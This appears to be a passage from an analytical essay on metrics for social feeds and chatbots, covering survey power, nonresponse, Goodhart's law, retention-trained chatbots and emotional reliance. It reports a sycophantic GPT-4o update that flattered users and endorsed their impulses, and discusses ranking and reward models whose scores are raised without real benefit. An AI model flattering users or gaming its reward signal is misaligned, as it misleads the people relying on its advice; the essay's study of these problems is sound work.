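Suppose the company decides to keep "worth your time", or a broader question about satisfaction or wellbeing. It then needs enough answers to tell whether a change has helped. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the number of answers in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

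| Difference in standard deviations | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 16 million |

The first row shows the effect on wellbeing of four weeks without Facebook. A change in ranking affects a person's life much less. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on wellbeing, polarisation and other broad outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the change and a group who had gone without it for six months. If half the answers came from each group, the survey could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. That is a useful upper limit on the effect of one large change, but most changes are much smaller.

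Surveys of satisfaction with the product have the same problem. Two platforms told the workshop that they used such surveys to evaluate launches or long-term progress, but participants agreed that most ranking changes had too little effect on the results to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document described these measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

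Retention is no more sensitive than a survey. The earlier example, a rise in next-day return from 50% to 50.05%, is also a change of 0.001 standard deviations. But a company has retention data for everyone. If only one person in 50 answers a survey, the company would have to send it to 800 million people in each group to detect a change that small.

### Getting more from each answer

A narrower survey question can help, because changing the feed has a larger effect on outcomes more closely tied to it. One platform at the workshop said that reducing unwanted contact from strangers among teenagers was possible, but raising their general wellbeing was quite difficult. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but measures of wellbeing didn't change. Answers to narrower questions are easier to act on, though someone still has to decide whether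 reducing social comparison is worthwhile in itself.

Asking the same people before the test also helps, because much of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people. If the correlation between a person's answers before and during the test is ρ, the company needs only this many in each group:

n ≈ (16/d²) × (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.7, that is about half as many.

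Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed people about single items, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers for every user and every item. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. The average of millions of such predictions will be precise, but it won't change if a new feed annoys people in a way that the model's inputs don't capture.

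Choosing weights is easier than judging a single launch, because the company can combine survey answers from many experiments. Suppose an extra standard deviation of late-night scrolling lowers satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. A typical test changes scrolling by 0.05 standard deviations, so it changes satisfaction by 0.01, which a test with 10,000 answers in each group would usually fail to detect.

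Now suppose the company has run 400 such tests and regresses the effect on satisfaction against the effect on scrolling. Each measured effect on satisfaction has a standard error of about 0.014. The standard error of the slope is:

0.014 / (√400 × 0.05) = 0.014

An estimate of −0.2 is then about 14 standard errors from zero, so the company can be confident that scrolling deserves a negative weight. The company would need 8 million answers in total, and the same correction for correlated errors as in a regression on retention. But it could collect the answers over several years, and it wouldn't need a conclusive result from each test. The company can therefore use a survey to set the weights even if the survey is far too noisy to use in deciding on next week's launch.

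### People who don't answer

More answers reduce random error, but not the bias that arises when some kinds of people respond more than others. Frequent surveys also make people less likely to answer the next one, as Partnership on AI points out.

Meta corrected for uneven response by weighting the answers so that the people who responded matched those who didn't in age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. But unhappy people may still ignore the survey more often than happy people of the same age and activity, which would make the average too high.

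Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer surveys regularly. A panel makes it easier to reach people who would otherwise ignore the surveys, and it lets the company track the same people as the feed changes.

Outside researchers have found panels expensive. Stray, Baker and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get 9,386 participants for a trial of alternative feeds (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). More than 80% of the money went on finding people. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, and the researchers suspect that confusion about when payments would arrive contributed to the dropout. A platform could recruit its own users much more cheaply, though it would still have to keep them answering.

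Nonresponse biases an A/B test most when the new version changes who responds, for example by driving away the people it annoys. Researchers can address this by contacting everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who have stopped using the app, and checking that the same share of each group responds. Stray and colleagues checked and found no significant difference in response rates between people with new feeds and those without.

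### Moods and changing standards

Someone in a bad mood after missing a train may give a good video two stars. In an A/B test, such moods will be about equally common in each group, so they mostly add noise, which the sample-size formula already accounts for.

Survey results become biased if the new version changes when people see the question. Suppose a survey appears at the end of a session, and the new feed keeps people up later. More of them will answer when they are tired, and their ratings of individual videos may fall even if the videos are just as good. A company can avoid this by choosing random times for the question before the test begins, and by asking about a period such as the past two weeks. But people forget, which is why Meta asked about each video immediately.

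Adaptation is harder to deal with. Suppose a company removes clickbait, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 3.9, and a year later it is back at 3.5. The benefit may have worn off, or people may now expect a feed without clickbait and judge it by a higher standard.

To tell these apart, the company can ask both groups to rate the same few videos. If people with the cleaner feed give an old clickbait video 1.5 and the other group gives it 2.5, the first group's standards have probably risen. The company could also switch people to the other feed for a week and then ask which they prefer. It could also ask about specific events, such as how many nights last week a person stayed up later than they meant to, because the answers depend less on anyone's standards.

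These remedies don't help if people have truly returned to their old level of happiness. A woman who no longer loses an hour a night to clickbait may be no more cheerful than before, but better rested and further along in her Spanish course. Whether she is better off depends on whether we define benefit by how she feels or by what she would choose on reflection, and a better-worded survey can't settle that.

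### Polite answers

Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. It is easy for a half-minute video to be "worth your time", and people may be reluctant to give a low rating to a product they use every day.

If everyone adds half a point to their ratings out of politeness, the difference between two groups stays the same. But if viewers give both a decent video and an excellent one a 5, a company could replace every excellent video with a decent one without changing the average. YouTube addressed this in one survey by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", four of which separated degrees of approval.

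Participants often got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves. But respondents then also have to guess how strangers would react, so a company that switches to the indirect question may get franker answers that no longer directly measure the respondent's own reaction.

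### When the survey becomes a target

Any measure can lose its meaning once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If surveys are the target, publishers and the company's own teams have a reason to raise the scores, and the ranking system is optimized to raise them.

Surveys are fairly hard for publishers to manipulate. A political campaign can get a thousand supporters to report an opponent's video, and users sometimes use reporting buttons this way. Platforms respond by capping the influence of reports or scoring how trustworthy each user's reports have been. A survey of randomly chosen viewers is harder to manipulate because the campaign can't choose whom the platform asks.

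The company's own staff have more control, because they can change the question's wording as well as its timing. Besides using an outside surveyor, the company can set the wording, timing and sample before each test. It can also keep a second question, about regret, that doesn't affect anyone's bonus. If satisfaction rises in the official survey but regret rises too, something has gone wrong.

The ranking system can raise the predicted survey answers without raising the real ones. Suppose the model has learned that people who finish a repair video usually call it worth their time. It may then give high scores to gossip videos with titles about repairs. Because the system picks the highest predictions from thousands of videos, it will tend to pick videos whose predictions are too high. A company will notice this if it surveys random viewers of the new feed, but not if it evaluates the feed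 with the same predictions it used for ranking.

### What workshop participants reported about retention

If ranking by survey answers also kept people coming back, companies would have little reason to resist it. Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that asking users what they want to see can increase retention more than ranking by engagement alone. They are more cautious in their detailed account, where several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not, depending on the wording and how the platform defined retention. They knew of no clear public evidence.

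The evidence for a gain in retention is therefore mostly testimony from people who had seen their own companies' data. They were well placed to know, but outsiders can't tell how large the gains were, or how many survey questions the platforms tried before finding one that worked. The correlation is also weaker evidence than a test in which the company ranked by the answers.

Facebook's published figures measure outcomes other than retention. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2022 the company reported on a model that used light negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, to predict what people would dislike. Adding it to the ranking improved "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

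In 2020 experiments, roughly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, in line with what platforms reported at the workshop. But a chronological feed isn't designed to show people what they would call worthwhile, so we can infer little from these results about a feed that ranks by survey answers.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to testing such a feed. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each person then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

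On average, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to recent ones from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets from those accounts. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger.

Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Time spent and what users say they want may therefore agree for most tweets but differ for political ones.

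The researchers next simulated a feed ranked by the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with the algorithm's choices, these tweets were less angry and made readers happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile to the other side overall.

The reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People also asked for fewer tweets from political opponents. Like retention, a survey of what readers want for themselves can miss harm to other people. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

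Nobody used the simulated feed, so Milli and colleagues can't say whether it would have raised or lowered retention. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from political opponents that people would be glad to see.

### Six months with a different feed

The participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did use the alternative feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues assigned people at random to the platforms' usual feeds or to one of five alternatives:

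- Constructive posts first moved up posts that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Constructive up, toxic down did the same, but also moved down insults and outrage.
- Surprising politics replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Shared appeal replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
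- Added news inserted stories from 95 reputable outlets.

All five feeds ranked posts by something other than engagement, but none ranked them by whether participants said they were worth seeing. The surprising politics feed chose some of its posts using participants' survey answers about their political views. The table shows the change in minutes of active use per day on a computer, compared with the usual feeds. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

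| Feed | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts first | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Surprising politics | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Shared appeal | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

People averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so some of these changes are proportionally large. Four of the five feeds lowered use of Facebook and raised use of X, and the fifth did the opposite. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume a better feed will reduce engagement. The results on X support this conclusion, although with so many comparisons, some of the statistically significant results could be due to chance.

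The paper also averages the five feeds on each platform, giving −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. These averages are almost identical to those for the two constructive feeds alone, which is odd because the other three feeds had quite different effects on X. It is therefore safer to rely on the separate results.

In the trial, the time people spent on their computers rose on some platforms and fell on others, but none of the figures measures retention. The extension also did not record anything people did on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

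The average effect on wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.04 to +0.03). People reported how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The trial could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to what the larger study found when people left Facebook for six weeks. It rules out a large change in wellbeing, but it would probably have missed an effect of the size most ranking changes could plausibly have.

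Questions more closely tied to the feed were again more sensitive. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The added news (−0.068) and the surprising politics (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline. The researchers suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones that people valued.

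Yet the added news also reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.044 standard deviations. A company would reject this feed if it fitted its weights to users' experience, but adopt it if it fitted them to political hostility. So a company that replaces retention with a survey must still decide, when it writes the question, what its product is for.

None of these trials fitted weights to survey answers and then recorded who came back. A platform could randomly assign users to weights fitted either to retention or to satisfaction over the past month, then track both outcomes in each group for a year. The two feeds would probably differ more than the old and new versions in an ordinary test. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in average satisfaction, the platform would need 40,000 answers in each group, or 80,000 in all, which is close to the 76,263 that Meta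 collected for "worth your time" alone.

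## Whether daily return to a chatbot shows that it helps

In its August 2025 statement *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks, and says it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expects the people ChatGPT helps to subscribe for the long term.

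OpenAI has a good reason to distrust time spent as a metric. Someone who wants a recipe converted to grams needs one message if the chatbot gets it right and four if it doesn't. Bing had the same problem with counting queries, and its engineers also turned to counting how often people came back.

### Why returning might mean more here

Many people open a chatbot with a task in mind and can soon tell whether it helped. They can see, for example, whether a spreadsheet formula adds up the column. If the formulas keep failing, they can switch to a similar chatbot without losing touch with friends, as they might if they left a social network. Subscribers also have to keep paying, so a renewal is better evidence of value than another visit to a free app, although some people forget to cancel.

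A chatbot used in this way meets the conditions of the revealed-preference argument better than a social feed does. It is more like a search engine, and Bing's users returned less often when Microsoft made its search results worse.

Return rates can understate how much a chatbot helps. If a chatbot teaches someone to write her own formulas, she may not return the next week, though she probably would if it gave her a finished formula each time.

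### Answers people can't check

People often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, so it is hard for them to notice when it is wrong. One of OpenAI's examples of good use is a person who needs to understand their lab results. If the chatbot's explanation is clear and reassuring but wrong, that person may well come back with their next results.

Two invented chatbots show how much this matters. Each answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. The careful one gets 10 wrong and admits it isn't sure about the other 15. The confident one gets 25 wrong and never admits doubt. Users find "I'm not sure" annoying, but a wrong answer puts them off three times as much if they discover it. If they discover a share f of the wrong answers, the total annoyance is:

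careful chatbot: 15 + 3 × 10f

confident chatbot: 3 × 25f

The chatbot with the lower score keeps more users. When users discover 90% of the mistakes, the careful chatbot scores 42 and the confident one 67.5, so the careful one keeps more. When they discover only 10%, the scores are 18 and 7.5, and the confident one keeps more. The order flips when users discover one third of the mistakes. Daily return is therefore a fair guide to whether a chatbot helps with spreadsheet formulas, where users discover most mistakes, but a poor guide for lab results, where they discover few. A company that pools all its users' visits can't tell which kind of question brought them back.

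Flattery causes similar trouble. A person who hears that his business plan is brilliant enjoys the conversation, but he may not learn that the plan is flawed until he has spent his savings.

### An update that did well in user tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

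OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves, much as ranking weights shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

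Someone asks, for example, whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good idea. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Primary reward | P(thumbs-up) | Total with thumbs weight 0.3 | Total with thumbs weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably not, and here is why" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| "It has potential!" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.30 |

Training favours the honest answer at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight. The order changes at 0.6.

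OpenAI then ran a small A/B test and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and what it calls "usage patterns". Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI didn't mention daily return in its explanation. That detail comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four unnamed employees told the reporters that people in the test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI later released. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record only that the company had been tracking since early 2023 how often people used the product. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated the argument that returning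 shows usefulness.

If the four employees are right, daily return did not reveal the problem with a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. The ratings and preferences also looked good, and nobody outside the company knows how much each metric counted in the decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and "did not fully account for how users ...".

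A longer test of retention might still have missed the problem, although the immediate complaints from users are some evidence that it would have caught it. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the updates of early 2025 had increased use. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot was the cause. Some of these people had been talking to it for many hours a day, but a count of daily users includes each of them only once, the same as someone who asks for one recipe.

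OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less flattering. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The memo shows that daily use was a company goal, but not that OpenAI fitted its reward weights to daily use.

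### Chatbots trained to bring people back

No AI laboratory is known to have published reward weights fitted to retention. Makers of social chatbots have come closest. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on records of how people used the Chai app. The app used this model to reject low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

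A later chatbot paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), warns that retention may not match what developers care about. It proposes average time spent per visiting user instead, the measure that OpenAI rejects.

Meta has described its methods in more detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model of which replies trained annotators preferred. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help choose training examples. It then compared versions in one-week A/B tests on two measures:

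- Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test in which a person used the chatbot. If the periods are days, someone who uses it on three days out of seven counts as 0.43.
- Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used it at all.

Breadth, a measure close to daily return, rose by 8.8% with the most successful version. Changes to recommender systems rarely produce gains this large. For example, sessions per user rose by 0.03% when Meta added a survey question to its video ranking. The measures and products differ, but retraining a chatbot can apparently change how often people return by far more than adjusting a feed can.

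Optimising the reward too hard can also backfire. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's about 71% of the time, but in the A/B test breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot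 and problematic use.

The researchers found no significant differences caused by the type of chatbot or conversation. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more.

The causal result is also weaker than it sounds. With about 327 people for each of the three voice and text options, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, or perhaps 0.16 after adjusting for people's answers at the start. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, an effect too small for this trial to detect reliably. Since every group used ChatGPT, the trial also couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

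The study also could not test OpenAI's claim about users returning. The researchers had asked people to come back every day, so a daily visit was partly a sign that someone was following instructions.

### Emotional reliance

A larger trial by the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute gives better evidence (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. The most eager version joked, described feelings and showed interest in the person, while the least eager was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

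The table shows how the relationship-seeking settings compared with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

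People with the warmer chatbot wanted more AI companionship afterwards, although they found it no more helpful and most of its appeal had faded. Their emotional health did not differ (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to +0.05), nor did their social health. This is direct experimental evidence against treating a wish to return as a sign of usefulness.

Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of visits and measured what people felt and intended, which some might never have acted on, so the study isn't quite evidence about returning. They also classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some of those ratings probably drifted that way by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is therefore more informative, and it suggests one additional such case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

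Both appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, since people disliked too much warmth from a chatbot. A company that tuned warmth to please users would therefore end up near the level that also makes them most attached.

Studies from 2026 have produced conflicting results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't answer again, but the correction relies on assumptions about those people. The study also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so it can't establish that this use caused the lower wellbeing.

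*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an AI wellbeing app. Students became less lonely over the semester with or without the app, but loneliness fell more steeply among those who had it. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even people who hardly used it, so the result doesn't come from counting only keen users. Returning to a chatbot for emotional support can evidently go with benefit when its designers aim for that.

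### Losing practice at a skill

A chatbot can also become harder to give up because its user gets worse at working without it. A manager might write a difficult email in 20 minutes alone and in 10 with a chatbot. After a year of using the chatbot for such emails, she might need 35 minutes alone. The chatbot would then save her 25 minutes instead of 10, giving her more reason to return, even though her emails would still take 10 minutes with it.

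Losing a skill by relying on a chatbot is another form of Becker and Murphy's stock of past use, and it isn't always harmful. Few people regret losing their skill at long division. A manager who has a chatbot help with her writing is still better off than before she started, as long as she never has to write without it. But a student who wants to learn French and has the chatbot write his essays doesn't learn the language, even though he returns as often as a student it teaches.

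The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues measured feelings and social life but not skills, so they can't show how much people return to a chatbot because they are out of practice at doing things without it.

### Memory that stays behind

Stored memory can keep people using a chatbot, even though it lacks the network of friends that keeps them on a messaging app. Suppose a woman has spent a year telling a chatbot about her allergies, her children's timetables and the plot of her novel. A rival would be worth 3 points more to her each month, but she would lose 18 points by having to explain everything again, so she would need six months to make up the loss. If she could take her history with her and lost only 3 points, she would need one month.

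A chatbot's memory helps a user who would otherwise have to mention her allergies every time she wants a recipe, but it also locks her in if she can't move it to another chatbot. Return rates combine the two effects, and an A/B test of a new memory feature would count both as success.

In the Oxford trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it, but found the chatbot no more engaging, likeable or helpful. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to matter, and participants couldn't take their conversations to a rival, so the trial provides little evidence about lock-in. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

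### Checking whether the help lasted

A company could measure usefulness separately from these reasons for returning by following up on conversations. For tasks with a clear result, it could sample conversations at random and check a week later whether the formula still worked or the repaired code was still in use. For questions about lab results, it could ask doctors to review a sample of answers, with the users' consent. The confident chatbot in the earlier example would do badly on these checks even if its users never discovered its mistakes.

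The company could also ask people about a particular conversation a month later, when someone who followed the chatbot's advice about a quarrel with his boss knows how things turned out. Timing matters because Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer chatbot's advantage in engagement shrank by 62% between the first and last sessions. Late answers still have the usual survey biases, and people forget, so reminding them what they asked would help.

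Each of the three mechanisms also needs its own test:

- For emotional reliance, the company could pay a random group to stay away for a few weeks, as researchers did with Facebook, and compare their mood and time with other people.
- For lost practice, it could test what regular users can do without the chatbot and compare them with people whom it had randomly offered hints instead of finished answers.
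- For memory, it could give a random half of users an easy way to move their history to a rival. If many more of them left, inconvenience had been keeping people there.

Companies have little commercial reason to run the last test. The other tests are more realistic, partly because changes to a chatbot can have large effects. If 30% of a test group use a product on a given day, an 8.8% gain, the size of Meta's best, would bring in about 26 more people per thousand. If the visit lowered each of those people's moods by half a standard deviation, the group's average would fall by about 0.013 standard deviations, which the company could detect with roughly 90,000 answers in each group. The same calculation for a small change to a feed gave 63 million answers per group.

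Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot makers may face the same forecasting problem as companies that run feeds. They warn that short tests over-represent very active users and leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test. A company should therefore draw its follow-up sample from everyone who had an account before the test began.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which makes behaviour a guardrail. In August it added that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It didn't say what the new measures were, or how much weight they would get if they conflicted with daily return.
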